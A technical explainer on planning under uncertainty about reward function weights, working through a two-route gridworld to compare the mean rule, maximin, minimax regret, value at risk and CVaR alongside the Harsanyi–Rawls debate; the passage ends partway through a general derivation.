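# Robust planning under uncertainty about reward function weights

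## Reward weights, gridworlds and uncertainty about what is wanted

Robust planning under uncertainty about reward function weights is a problem in sequential decision theory, which studies series of choices that affect each other. The planner has a good enough model of its surroundings to predict where each move leads, but it lacks an exact account of what the people it serves care about. For example, a delivery robot may have a perfect map of a garden but no information on whether the owner minds wheel tracks on the lawn. The robot has a set of candidate reward functions, each of which puts a different value on the lawn, and it must choose a single route before it is told which function is right.

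This mix of good knowledge about the world and poor knowledge about rewards is common. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, point out that how a domain works often stays fairly stable, so software can learn it from data, while rewards differ between users. People also find it very hard to turn a preference into a number. They would have to do so for every situation the planner might meet, and they may confuse the value of a situation in itself with the value of the situations it can lead to.

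### The Markov decision process

The standard model for such problems, in use since the 1950s, is the Markov decision process (MDP). A simple example is a gridworld, a board of square cells across which an agent (the robot or program that makes the choices) moves one cell at a time. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ran experiments on a board of 128 by 128 cells. Each of the 16,384 cells is a state, and in every state the agent has four actions, one for each compass direction. The transition probabilities give the chance of reaching each next state after each action. On this board, there is a 30% chance that the chosen move fails and a random one replaces it. The process is "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. A reward function assigns a number to each state (or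 to each state and action), positive for something good and negative for something bad.

A policy is a rule for picking actions. In general, the choice may depend on the whole history of states and actions, and it may be random. A stationary policy depends only on the current state. With a single known reward function, some policy that assigns one fixed action to each state does at least as well as every other policy. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) proves this classical result from first principles.

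The measure of a policy is its return, the sum of the rewards it collects, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Abbeel and Ng set γ at 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counts for a little over a third as much as an immediate one. When moves have random results, the return is random too, and the usual aim is to maximize its expected value. Trips that always end within a limited number of steps need no discount, and in *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) add up the rewards over a fixed horizon without one. Grand-Clément notes that in the discounted model, doubling every reward or adding the same constant to each doesn't change the best policy, so a single weight means little until it is compared with the others.

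### Rewards as weights times features

A reward function on 16,384 cells could in principle need 16,384 separate numbers. Linear rewards cut this down. A feature is a measurable property of a state, such as whether the cell is grass, and φ(s) is the list of feature values in state s. The reward weights w give the amount that each feature adds to the reward or subtracts from it:

r(s) = w · φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

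Abbeel and Ng divided their gridworld into 64 square blocks of 256 cells and gave each block one feature, equal to 1 inside the block and 0 outside it, so 64 weights determine the reward in every cell. An error in one weight makes the reward wrong in all 256 cells of its block.

For a path through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, without a discount, the weights come out of the sum as a common factor:

w · φ(s₀) + w · φ(s₁) + … + w · φ(s_T) = w · [φ(s₀) + φ(s₁) + … + φ(s_T)] = w · f

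The vector f holds the path's feature counts, the total of each feature along the path. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) uses this form to model how taxi drivers choose routes in Pittsburgh. The road network has more than 300,000 segments, but 22 counts describe any route through it: the miles driven on each category of road (by type, speed and number of lanes) and the number of turns of each type. Two routes with the same 22 counts have the same reward, whatever the weights are.

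Discounting and averaging over chance are both linear, so the weights still factor out. Abbeel and Ng write the value of a policy π as w · μ(π), where μ(π) is the expected discounted sum of the features along the way, or the feature counts of the policy rather than of one path. Grand-Clément works in finer detail, with an occupancy frequency x(s, a) for each state s and action a. This is the probability that the agent is in s and chooses a at time t, multiplied by γᵗ and summed over all t. The return is then the sum of x(s, a) · r(s, a) over all states and actions.

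A policy's feature counts and occupancy frequencies do not depend on the reward weights. A planner can therefore compute the feature counts once and score the policy under a thousand candidate rewards with one dot product each. This is a large part of why planning with unknown weights is feasible.

Someone still has to choose the features, and uncertainty about the weights does not make up for a missing feature. Abbeel and Ng allow the true reward to differ from the linear form by a residual, and their method's guarantee then weakens in proportion to the largest residual. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021) note in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* that other systems use a neural network instead of the weighted list. The uncertainty is then about the network's parameters.

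### Three kinds of uncertainty

The reward weights are fixed but unknown. Whether the owner minds tracks on the lawn does not change from one drive across it to the next, so an error in the weight repeats in every lawn cell. If the planner's weight is off by 10 per cell, its estimate of the return for a path over five lawn cells is off by 50.

Uncertainty about where an action leads comes in two forms. An agent in Abbeel and Ng's gridworld may know that 30% of moves go astray without knowing which ones. In other problems, the agent is also unsure of the 30% figure. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses the term internal uncertainty for chance within a known MDP and parametric uncertainty for not knowing the MDP's parameters. Unknown reward weights are also a form of parametric uncertainty, but they are much easier to handle than unknown transition probabilities. Grand-Clément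 attributes this difference to the return being linear in the rewards but not in the transition probabilities, since changing the probabilities at one cell alters how often the agent reaches every cell beyond it. Problems with unknown transition probabilities need stronger assumptions to be tractable.

Rewards may also vary at random from visit to visit. For example, a ferry's fare might change every hour, with known odds for each fare. A planner that maximizes expected return can replace the fare with its mean, and over many crossings the average fare settles near that mean. An error in the estimate of an unknown weight does not average out in this way, because it is the same on every crossing.

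Javed and colleagues observe that most earlier work on safe and robust reinforcement learning guards against chance or error in the transitions and takes one reward function as given. A planner designed this way will keep away from a cliff in case it slips, but it will drive over a lawn if its reward function gives no penalty for grass. Some of the mathematics still applies when the reward function is uncertain. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats the unknown parameters of an MDP, in either the transitions or the rewards, as random variables and applies a risk measure to the resulting distribution of future reward.

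The return an agent can guarantee can depend heavily on whether it sees its rewards as they come in. Grand-Clément gives an example with one state and two actions. One action gives a reward of 1 at every step and the other gives 0, but the agent does not know which is which. If it never sees the rewards, the best it can guarantee is an expected return of ½/(1 − γ), or 5 when γ is 0.9, by tossing a coin at every step. If it does see them, it can toss the coin once, learn which action gives the reward and stay with that action, for an expected return of ½ + γ/(1 − γ), or 9.5. This gain disappears if the candidate reward functions also include every blend of these two, including the one in which both actions give one half.

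Regan and Boutilier call the observability of reward "a convenient fiction", except in a few settings with simple, measurable standards of performance. A robot's camera can detect grass but not the owner's annoyance. In the basic planning problem, the agent therefore observes states but not rewards, so it learns nothing about the weights by moving around.

### Where the candidates come from

Uncertainty about the reward can be represented as a set of candidate reward functions or as a probability distribution over them. Regan and Boutilier use an unranked set containing every reward function that fits the bounds stated by a user or expert, the user's answers to questions, or the user's observed behavior. Javed and colleagues use a probability distribution, which they say can come from experience with earlier tasks, a person's demonstrations, a person's preferences between demonstrations,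 or a proxy reward, which is the reward function a designer wrote down and may differ from the one intended.

These sources usually do not determine the weights uniquely. Ziebart and colleagues point out that many different weights make the same demonstration optimal. Setting every weight to zero always does so, because every path is then equally good.

Bayes' rule converts evidence into probabilities over the candidates. For weights w and evidence D it reads:

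P(w | D) = P(D | w) × P(w) / P(D)

Here P(w) is the prior, the probability of w before the evidence D. The likelihood, P(D | w), is the probability of the evidence if w were the true weights. P(D) is the sum of the numerator over all candidates, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The result, P(w | D), is the posterior.

Suppose a patch of unfamiliar ground is either harmless or costly to cross, with a prior of 0.5 for each, and a neighbor who knows the ground walks over it. If the neighbor would do so with probability 0.9 on harmless ground and 0.1 on costly ground, the posterior probability of "costly" is

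(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.1

Evidence that is equally probable under both candidates does not change their probabilities. If the neighbor's errand had led nowhere near the patch, the posterior would have stayed at 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the same reasoning in their work on proxy rewards. A designer who tested a reward function only on boards without lava has supplied no evidence about the weight on lava.

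With two candidates, the denominator in Bayes' rule is a sum of two terms, but with dozens of weights that can each take any value, it becomes an integral that can rarely be computed exactly. In the model of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, even the likelihood contains such an integral, and each point in it requires solving a planning problem. Researchers therefore draw samples, typically by Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves through the space of weights and visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The planner then treats the resulting list of perhaps a thousand weight vectors as the posterior, giving each entry a probability of one in a thousand.

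A short list can miss a rare candidate. If "costly" has a posterior probability of 0.1, ten independent draws have a 35% chance of missing it, while with fifty draws the chance is about half a percent. This is a weakness in a planner meant to guard against bad cases, because the planner cannot weigh a candidate that is not on the list, whatever decision rule it uses.

### The two-route grid

The two-route grid is a small example that reduces the planning problem to one choice. The start and the goal are six steps apart in the bottom row of a board, and a strip of unknown terrain, two cells wide and two rows high, lies directly between them. The short route goes straight across in 6 steps, 2 of which land on the strip. The long route goes two rows up, six cells across and two rows down, for a total of 10 steps, all on known terrain. Moves always succeed, and rewards are not discounted.

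The reward depends on two features, the number of steps and the number of unknown cells. Their weights are (−1, 0) with probability 0.9 and (−1, −10) with probability 0.1. Every step therefore gives a reward of −1, and unknown cells either add nothing or add −10 each. The feature counts are (6, 2) for the short route and (10, 0) for the long one. Multiplying each count by its weight and adding the results gives a route's return.

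| Route | Steps | Unknown cells | Return if the terrain is harmless (probability 0.9) | Return if it is costly (probability 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 6 | 2 | −6 | −26 |
| Long | 10 | 0 | −10 | −10 |

A route's exposure is the number of cells of unknown value it crosses. The two on the short route share one weight, so the route returns either −6 or −26. If each cell's extra penalty were drawn separately, like the ferry fare, the route would return −16 with probability 0.18, and the probability of −26 would fall from 0.1 to 0.01.

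The agent does not observe reward as it moves, so it learns nothing about the second cell of the strip by visiting the first. It can therefore choose its whole route before it starts.

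## Why averaging the candidate rewards ignores the uncertainty, and when caution is justified

The simplest way to choose between the two routes is to average over the candidate rewards. The mean rule multiplies a plan's return under each candidate by that candidate's probability, adds the results and selects the plan with the highest total. The short route averages 0.9 × (−6) + 0.1 × (−26) = −8 and the long route −10, so an agent that follows the rule crosses the strip. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues decided against this rule for their robot. They had worked out a probability distribution to represent the robot's uncertainty about its reward, and an agent that maximizes the average uses only the mean of that distribution.

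### The equivalence with planning for the mean reward

Let the candidates have weights w₁, …, w_N and probabilities p₁, …, p_N, and let f be the feature counts of some plan. The plan's average return is

p₁(w₁ · f) + … + p_N(w_N · f) = (p₁w₁ + … + p_N w_N) · f = w̄ · f

where w̄ is the vector of mean weights. The right-hand side is the return of the same plan in an ordinary MDP with the single reward function w̄. The two sides agree for every plan, so a plan that is best on average over the candidates is also best for w̄. On the two-route grid, the mean weights are 0.9 × (−1, 0) + 0.1 × (−1, −10) = (−1, −1), and the short route's 6 steps and 2 unknown cells again give −8.

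Taking f outside the sum requires f to be the same under every candidate. This holds as long as the agent gets no evidence about the weights while acting, because it then behaves identically whichever candidate is true. An agent that could observe rewards or ask a question could adapt its route to what it learned, and the equivalence would fail. It would also fail if the weights were correlated with the transition probabilities, for instance if wheels tend to slip on exactly the ground that the owner wants avoided. The same proof covers any reward function, including a neural network, if occupancy frequencies replace feature counts and the planner averages the networks' outputs rather than their parameters.

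The spread of the candidates therefore has no effect on the plan. An agent will take the same route whether it knows that each unknown cell carries an extra penalty of 1, sees a 10% chance of an extra penalty of 10, or gives equal odds to a bonus of 999 and a penalty of 1,001.

The size of a possible harm does affect the plan, through the mean. If the extra penalty per cell rises from 10 to 30, the short route averages −12 and the mean rule selects the detour, with the switch occurring at a penalty of 20. But the size matters only when the bad possibilities outweigh the good ones. If an agent has no evidence about lava and gives it a prior that is symmetric around zero, the mean weight is zero whether the candidates run from −10 to 10 or from −10,000 to 10,000, and the agent will drive across lava to save a step. A defender of the mean rule can answer that the prior is at fault, since a strange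 patch in a garden is more likely to be a flower bed than something the owner wants driven over.

### The case for averaging

Expected utility theory supports the mean rule because its utilities already reflect a person's attitude to risk. On the theory's standard account, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s, a person's choices between lotteries determine their utility scale. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, gives the example of someone who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000. In his view, this person attaches at least a thousand times as much utility to $1,000 as to $5 because they need the large sum badly and will hardly miss the small one, rather than because they enjoy gambling.

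If the weights on the two-route grid are utilities of this kind, then an owner with the weights (−1, −10) is indifferent between one extra step and a 10% chance of one crossed cell. A planner that added a penalty for risk would count the owner's dislike of it twice. Such weights can be obtained from people. Regan and Boutilier note that a question about the size of a reward can be posed as a standard gamble, in which the user chooses between a certain outcome and a lottery.

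Few reward functions are built this way, and a designer who types in −10 has probably not thought about lotteries. The argument also has a gap, because the lotteries that set the scale hold the person's preferences fixed. The owner who minds the tracks has weighed a chance of tracks against a longer trip, but not a chance of being someone who doesn't mind them. The agent's gamble is between two utility functions, so the mean rule needs a further premise about how to combine them.

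Philosophers who work on moral uncertainty have defended a premise of this kind. Their problem is how to act when one has some credence in several moral theories that disagree. The choiceworthiness of an option is the strength of the reasons for it according to one theory, and its expected choiceworthiness is the average over theories, weighted by credence:

EC(A) = P(T₁) × CW₁(A) + … + P(T_N) × CW_N(A)

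This has the same form as the mean rule, with theories as the candidates. MacAskill and Ord (2018) argue in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* that one should maximize this quantity whenever possible. They argue against rival views such as My Favorite Theory, which recommends acting on the theory with the highest credence. On the two-route grid, this means acting on the candidate that treats the strip as harmless and crossing it, even if the other candidate assigned a penalty of a million per cell. Averaging at least lets a less probable candidate affect the choice when much is at stake.

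Averaging may give too much weight to improbable candidates with extreme penalties. If the agent assigns a probability of one in a million to a penalty of ten million per cell, the short route averages −26 and the mean rule selects the detour, so a planner that averages is not always the bolder one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* treats this domination by tiny probabilities and enormous stakes as a problem for both consequentialists and non-consequentialists.

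### The dispute over the worst case

Maximin, the oldest cautious rule, ranks each plan by its lowest return under any candidate. It selects the long route, whose lowest return is −10, over the other route, whose lowest return is −26. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) called the rule minimax because he worked with losses. He thought it was generally a reasonable solution when no prior distribution exists or the experimenter does not know it. The agent on the two-route grid has probabilities, so Wald's reason applies to it only if those probabilities cannot be trusted.

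Harsanyi argued against maximin with an example about two jobs. A New Yorker can have a dull, badly paid job at home or an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight the next day. Dying in a plane crash is worse than having a dull job, so maximin requires staying, however safe the flight and however good the Chicago job. Harsanyi thinks it is irrational to let an outcome decide a choice regardless of how unlikely it is. Similarly, a robot following maximin takes the detour whether "costly" has a probability of one in ten or one in a billion.

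Harsanyi was criticizing the political philosopher John Rawls. Both men asked which social rules people would choose if they did not know their own position in society. Harsanyi assumed that every position was equally likely and concluded that people would maximize average utility. Rawls held that people would have no basis for assigning probabilities and would use maximin, so the rules should favor the worst-off. Harsanyi replied that nobody can avoid probabilities. Someone who must choose between receiving $100 if a politician wins and $100 if the politician loses reveals whether they consider a win at least or at most 50% likely. He argued that a person who follows maximin in effect treats the worst case as certain or nearly certain.

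Wald's theory makes this last claim more exact. Under fairly weak conditions, a minimax solution is also the best plan on average for some prior, the "least favorable" one, under which the best achievable average is lowest. On the two-route grid, any prior that gives "costly" a probability of at least 0.2 is least favorable, so choosing the detour does not amount to treating harm as nearly certain. Harsanyi's charge becomes fairer as the detour gets longer. With a known route of 24 steps, maximin still avoids the strip (−24 against −26), while an agent that averages would avoid it only if it gave "costly" a probability of at least 0.9.

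Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed less about decision theory than about moral ideals, since Rawls wanted to model autonomy and reciprocity and Harsanyi wanted to model impersonality. If so, their dispute does little to settle how a robot with one owner should handle uncertainty about its reward. Discounting a position in society can sacrifice the person who occupies it, but a robot that discounts an unlikely candidate reward sacrifices no one, because only one of the candidates is true.

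The statistician L. J. Savage had a separate objection to maximin, which he called "utterly untenable for statistics" (quoted in *Minimax, Information and Ultrapessimism*, Parmigiani, 1992). *Minimax and the value of information* (Sadler, 2015) identifies the crux of the objection as the rule's potential to lead someone to ignore even extensive information. In the two-route grid, suppose a free test classifies the strip correctly 99% of the time. If the strip is costly, an agent that follows the test averages −10.16, because it crosses by mistake one time in a hundred. An agent that always takes the detour gets −10, so a maximin agent ignores the test.

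Savage's alternative was minimax regret, which measures each plan's shortfall from the best plan for the same candidate. Always taking the detour has a regret of 4 if the strip is harmless, while obeying the test never has an expected regret above 0.16, so minimax regret prefers obeying the test. Regan and Boutilier, who adopt minimax regret for MDPs, remark that Savage suggested it without endorsing it. Parmigiani shows that minimax regret can also be "ultrapessimistic" in Savage's sense, with an example in which maximin is not.

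### Caution short of the worst case

Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, takes a position between Harsanyi and Rawls. Her risk-weighted expected utility starts from the worst outcome, which is the guaranteed minimum, and adds each possible improvement multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of getting that improvement or better and r is the chooser's risk function. If r(p) = p, the result is the ordinary mean. If r(p) = p², uncertain improvements count for less than in the mean. If r(p) = 0 for all p below 1, they count for nothing and the rule becomes maximin.

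Buchak's example is a job at a start-up with utilities of 1, 4, 6 and 7 and probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.29 and 0.01. Its mean utility is 4.01, slightly better than a safe job worth 4. With r(p) = p², its risk-weighted value is 1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1, or about 3.1, so the agent prefers the safe job. On the two-route grid, the same risk function gives the short route a value of −26 + 0.81 × 20 = −9.8, so this fairly cautious agent still narrowly prefers to cross. With r(p) = p³, the value falls to −11.4 and the agent takes the detour.

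Buchak maintains that such agents are rational. Utilities and probabilities don't determine how to combine the possible outcomes into one value, and taking the mean is only one way to do it. Her earlier paper *Risk and Tradeoffs* (2014) discusses a well-known pattern of choices described by the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million, but also prefer $1 million for certain to a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. No assignment of utilities makes both choices maximize expected utility, because the two preferences reduce to opposite inequalities. With r(p) = p², both choices fit if $5 million has twice the utility of $1 million and nothing has zero utility. This is good evidence that utilities don't capture everything people feel about risk. It is weaker evidence about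 what is rational, since a defender of expected utility can call the pattern a mistake, or can say that getting nothing feels worse when you could have had a million for certain.

Buchak's remarks on choosing for other people come closer to the robot's situation. Suppose an acquaintance has hurt a shoulder, and it may be a spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but badly aggravate a pulled muscle, while ice would help a little at best. Buchak thinks we should choose ice because, within reason, we may not impose a risk that the person might reasonably refuse. But she sees no such default when we don't know what the person likes. If we fetch ice cream for a friend and don't know whether they prefer chocolate or vanilla, we can only guess.

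Buchak's argument gives no reason for caution in the ice cream case, where a wrong flavor is about equally bad either way. Unknown reward weights resemble that case, but the possible mistakes can differ in severity. On the two-route grid, an unnecessary detour reduces the reward by 4, while an unwelcome crossing reduces it by 16. The robot also doesn't know how much risk the owner would accept from a machine that is guessing at the owner's wishes, and Buchak does recommend caution when someone's attitude to risk is unknown. An agent with several users faces a further difficulty. *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (2020) argues that Buchak's approach, extended to uncertain prospects, can recommend choices that go against the unanimous preferences of rational individuals.

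### Candidates without a common scale

MacAskill and Ord's qualification, "when it is possible to do so", is important because the scale of a utility function u is as arbitrary as that of a reward function. For any positive a, au + b describes the same preferences as u. The constant b doesn't affect the mean rule's choice, because it changes every plan's return under that candidate equally. It can change the choice under cautious rules, which is why they need a reference point. The factor a can change the mean rule's choice. For example, tripling both weights of the costly candidate, from (−1, −10) to (−3, −30), makes the mean rule select a different plan, even though that candidate's preferences are unchanged.

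| Scale | Advantage of the short route if harmless, times 0.9 | Advantage of the long route if costly, times 0.1 | Mean rule selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 | 0.1 × 16 = 1.6 | Short |
| Costly candidate tripled | 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 | 0.1 × 48 = 4.8 | Long |
| Each candidate's best route set to 1, worst to 0 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | Short |

The last row normalizes the candidate rewards by giving them the same maximum and minimum. Rawls had criticized this way of comparing utilities between people, along with another that equates the smallest differences each person can notice, and Harsanyi agreed that both require arbitrary moral assumptions. With only two routes, the normalization turns the mean rule into a vote weighted by probability, and the short route wins 0.9 to 0.1 however large the possible loss under the costly candidate. The result also depends on which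 other routes exist. At a cost of 30 per cell, the normalized rule still selects the short route. If we add a 66-step loop over known ground, which nobody would choose under either candidate, the normalized averages become 0.90 for the short route and 0.94 for the long one, so the rule selects the long route.

Maximin needs a common scale too, so the lack of one is not a reason for caution, though it is sometimes offered as one. If the harmless candidate's weights are tripled instead, the long route returns −30 under that candidate. This is now the lowest figure in the comparison, so maximin selects the short route. If the scales are incomparable, there is no fact about which candidate is worst for a plan.

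The rewards in the two-route grid share a common scale because each step subtracts 1 under both candidates. This assumption is plausible when the candidates are guesses about one person whose dislike of waiting is not in doubt. It is less safe for weights inferred from data. In the likelihood that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use for a designer's choice of reward function, the true weights appear only multiplied by β, which measures the designer's competence. Doubling all the weights and halving β leaves the likelihood unchanged, so we cannot tell from the evidence whether the designer is competent with mild preferences or careless with strong ones. The scale has to come from the prior or from a convention about the length of the weight vector.

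### Unreliable probabilities

A planner's probabilities may be unreliable, particularly for disasters. On the two-route grid, the mean rule switches routes when the probability of "costly" passes 0.2, and few people could judge a garden owner's tastes well enough to say whether that probability is 0.1 or 0.25. The problem is worst for a feature such as untested lava, because the plan then depends entirely on the prior.

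One response is to use a range of probabilities instead of a single one. If the agent assumes only that the probability lies between 0.05 and 0.25, the short route averages between −7 and −11, and an agent that guards against the worst of these averages takes the detour. Harsanyi would say that it is acting as if the probability were 0.25. That is true of this choice, but the choice isn't foolish, because the agent considers 0.25 credible.

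Maximin still depends on doubtful judgments because, although it ignores the candidates' probabilities, it is very sensitive to which candidates are on the list. If we add a candidate with a probability of one in a billion under which every supposedly known cell gives 30 less reward, the worst returns become −126 for the short route, which crosses 4 such cells, and −310 for the long route, which crosses 10. Maximin now sends the robot over the strip, although the averages hardly change. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) gives more ordinary examples of excessive caution, such as a robot that avoids a patch of red flooring because it could conceivably be lava, or an autonomous car that never merges onto a busy highway. Caution also means missing opportunities. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their risk-averse robot would avoid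 an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava.

Brown and colleagues contrast a car that meets an unknown object on the road with a vacuuming robot that meets an unknown pattern on the floor, and they recommend caution for the car. The example is persuasive about the car but is not an argument against averaging. A collision is far worse than a badly vacuumed floor, so a car that maximizes mean reward will already slow down if the mean includes a realistic chance of a collision. Extra caution is useful when nobody has good grounds for the number that would go into the mean.

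### Losses that cannot be undone

The weights can also reflect how permanent a loss is. If wheel tracks kill the grass and the owner will mind for three seasons instead of one, the extra penalty per cell is 30 instead of 10, and the mean rule selects the detour. But the planner will still undercount a permanent loss if its horizon is too short. If a robot adds up rewards over a fixed number of steps, the total leaves out the later errands it can't run because it drove into lava. A longer horizon or an explicit penalty at the end fixes this.

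The unknown weight is fixed, which also weakens the popular defense of averaging that good and bad luck even out over many trials. A thousand crossings of one owner's strip return either −6,000 or −26,000 in total, never anything near the mean of −8,000, whereas a thousand detours would return −10,000. This does not refute the mean rule, because expected utility theory does not depend on repetition, and Harsanyi's postulates apply to a single choice as much as to a thousand.

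With a thousand different owners whose tastes are independent, the gains and losses do average out. About 100 owners will mind, and crossing all thousand strips returns roughly −8,000. But the loss now falls on particular people. About 900 owners get −6 and 100 get −26, when everyone could have had −10, so the dispute between Rawls and Harsanyi applies in full. Rawls's principle favors the detour. Harsanyi objected to that principle with a case in which there is one dose of antibiotic and two patients with pneumonia, one otherwise healthy and one dying of cancer. Under the principle, the dying patient gets the dose and lives a few more months, while the other dies. Buchak's rule for societies, which has the same form as her rule for gambles, gives the worse-off extra weight but not all of it. With the squared function, crossing comes to −9.8 per owner, compared with −10 for the detour, so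 the fleet would still take the short route.

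## Decision rules compared on one grid: short path or safe detour

A cautious planner needs a decision rule, which is a formula that turns a route's returns under the candidate rewards into a single score. The long route on the two-route grid returns −10 under both candidates, so most rules score it at −10. Their scores differ for the short route, which returns −6 with probability 0.9 and −26 with probability 0.1. In the formulas below, wᵢ is the weight vector of candidate i and f is the vector of a plan's feature counts.

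### Rules without probabilities

Maximin, which goes by a plan's lowest return, has the simplest formula:

score(f) = minᵢ (wᵢ · f)

Maximin selects the detour here, and would select any known route of up to 25 steps over the short one. Choosing between the routes at random doesn't improve the worst case. If the agent takes the short route with probability x, its expected return is −10 + 4x under the harmless candidate and −10 − 16x under the harmful one. The lower of these is highest when x is 0, meaning the agent always takes the detour. Randomizing helps maximin only when different plans have different worst candidates, as in Grand-Clément's example, where only one of two actions gives a reward.

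A softer version, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, weights a plan's best return by a and its worst return by 1 − a. The short route then scores −26 + 20a, so the agent takes it if a is above 0.8.

Minimax regret compares a plan with the best plan g for the same candidate:

regretᵢ(f) = max_g (wᵢ · g) − wᵢ · f

The rule selects the plan whose largest regret is smallest.

| Plan | Regret if harmless | Regret if costly | Largest regret |
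|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Long route | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Short route with probability 0.2, otherwise long | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

If the agent can't randomize, it takes the detour, because the detour's largest regret is 4 and the short path's is 16. Regan and Boutilier point out that no other policy could have beaten the chosen one by more than its largest regret, here 4, whichever candidate reward function is true.

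The agent can lower its maximum expected regret from 4 to 3.2 by choosing its route at random. Crossing with probability x gives an expected regret of 4(1 − x) if the strip is harmless and 16x if it is costly, and both equal 3.2 at x = 0.2. No other plan has a lower maximum, because if "costly" had a probability of 0.2, both routes would have an average regret of 3.2, and so would any mixture of them. But 3.2 is an average over the random choice, and an owner who minds the tracks still has a one in five chance of getting −26. In *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) search only for policies that don't randomize, mainly to keep the computation manageable, though they note that randomizing may do better on some problems.

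Lutz and colleagues also consider a planner who finds out which candidate is true just before setting out, but can choose only among a few plans prepared in advance. In their benchmarks, going from one plan to two reduced regret the most. On the two-route grid, having both routes ready would reduce regret from 4 to 0.

Minimax regret is usually less cautious than maximin. Regan and Boutilier explain that it penalizes a policy under a reward function only if another policy would have done better under that function. Suppose the known route had 20 steps. Maximin would still select it, since −20 is better than the short route's worst case of −26. Minimax regret would select the short route, because its regret would be 6 if the strip is costly, while the known route's regret would be 14 if the strip is harmless.

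### Rules that use the posterior

One way to use the probabilities is to start from the mean and subtract a penalty for spread:

score(f) = mean return − k × standard deviation

The short route has a mean of −8 and a standard deviation of 20 × √(0.9 × 0.1) = 6, so it scores −8 − 6k. The agent takes the detour once k exceeds 1/3. This rule also penalizes variance that comes from possible gains. Suppose an unknown cell adds 100 with probability 0.1 and otherwise adds nothing. Its mean is 10 and its standard deviation is 30, so with k = 1 it scores −20 and the agent avoids it, even though it could only have helped.

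The percentile rule, also known as value at risk, looks only at the bad end. It scores a plan by the highest return that the plan will reach or exceed with a stated probability:

score(f) = the largest x for which P(w · f ≥ x) is at least the stated probability

*Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration*, by Delage and Mannor, presents this rule as a trade-off between optimism and pessimism about an uncertain MDP. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) recommends such guarantees because they make a deployed policy less likely to disappoint stakeholders, who can gather more data or switch strategies if the guarantee is poor.

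On the two-route grid, the short route scores −6 if the stated probability is 90% and −26 if it is 91%. A planner who asks for 90% therefore takes the short route, and would still take it if the possible penalty were a million per cell. Brown and colleagues object more generally that value at risk ignores outcomes in the tail beyond the chosen percentile, which is a serious fault when disasters are rare but severe.

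CVaR corrects this by averaging over the whole of the worst share q. If q is at least 0.1, the worst share contains all of the costly candidate's probability and fills the remaining q − 0.1 with the harmless one:

score(short) = [0.1 × (−26) + (q − 0.1) × (−6)] / q = −6 − 2/q

This equals −10 at q = 0.5, so an agent that guards against the worst 50% is indifferent between the routes. An agent that guards against a smaller share takes the detour. For the worst 10% or less, the short route scores −26, the same as under maximin. The two rules disagree when harm is less probable. If "costly" had a probability of 0.01, the CVaR of the worst 10% would be −8 and the agent would take the short route, but maximin would still select the detour.

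The usual textbook definition of CVaR, the average of all returns at or below the value at risk, fails for a short list of candidates. For the worst 50% of the short route's returns, the value at risk is −6. Every possible return is at or below −6, so the definition gives the plain mean of −8 instead of −10. Brown and colleagues therefore use a formula that also works for discrete candidates:

CVaR = max over σ of { σ − (1/q) × average of max(0, σ − return) }

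With q = 0.5, the best σ is −6. The return falls 20 below σ with probability 0.1, so the average shortfall is 2, and −6 − 2/0.5 = −10.

Value at risk can also penalize a plan for spreading its exposure. Suppose terrains A and B each have a 10% chance of carrying an extra penalty of 10 per cell, independently of each other. One route crosses two cells of A, and another crosses one cell of each. Both lose 2 on average. The route over A alone has a 90% chance of losing nothing, so its value at risk at 90% is 0. The mixed route has only an 81% chance of losing nothing, so it scores −10, even though its chance of losing 20 is 1% rather than 10%. CVaR over the worst 10% favors the mixed route, which scores −11 against −20 for the route over A.

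The soft-robust objective of Brown and colleagues mixes CVaR with the mean:

score(f) = λ × mean return + (1 − λ) × CVaR

With CVaR over the worst 10%, the short route scores −8λ − 26(1 − λ) = −26 + 18λ. This beats the detour's −10 only if λ exceeds 8/9, so a planner can give the mean seven times the weight of the tail and still take the detour. On this grid, λ = 8/9 has the same effect as using CVaR alone over the worst 50%. With more candidates the two would differ, since only the mixture depends on differences among the better half of outcomes.

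### How many extra steps an unknown cell justifies

All these results come from one grid with a detour of 4 extra steps. To generalize them, let the short route cross n unknown cells, each with an extra penalty of c with probability p, and let the known route be D steps longer. The cells share one weight, so either all of them carry the penalty or none do. Leaving out the steps that both routes have in common, the short route averages −pcn and the long route returns −D. The mean rule crosses when

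D > pcn

Maximin uses the full penalty, so it crosses when

D > cn

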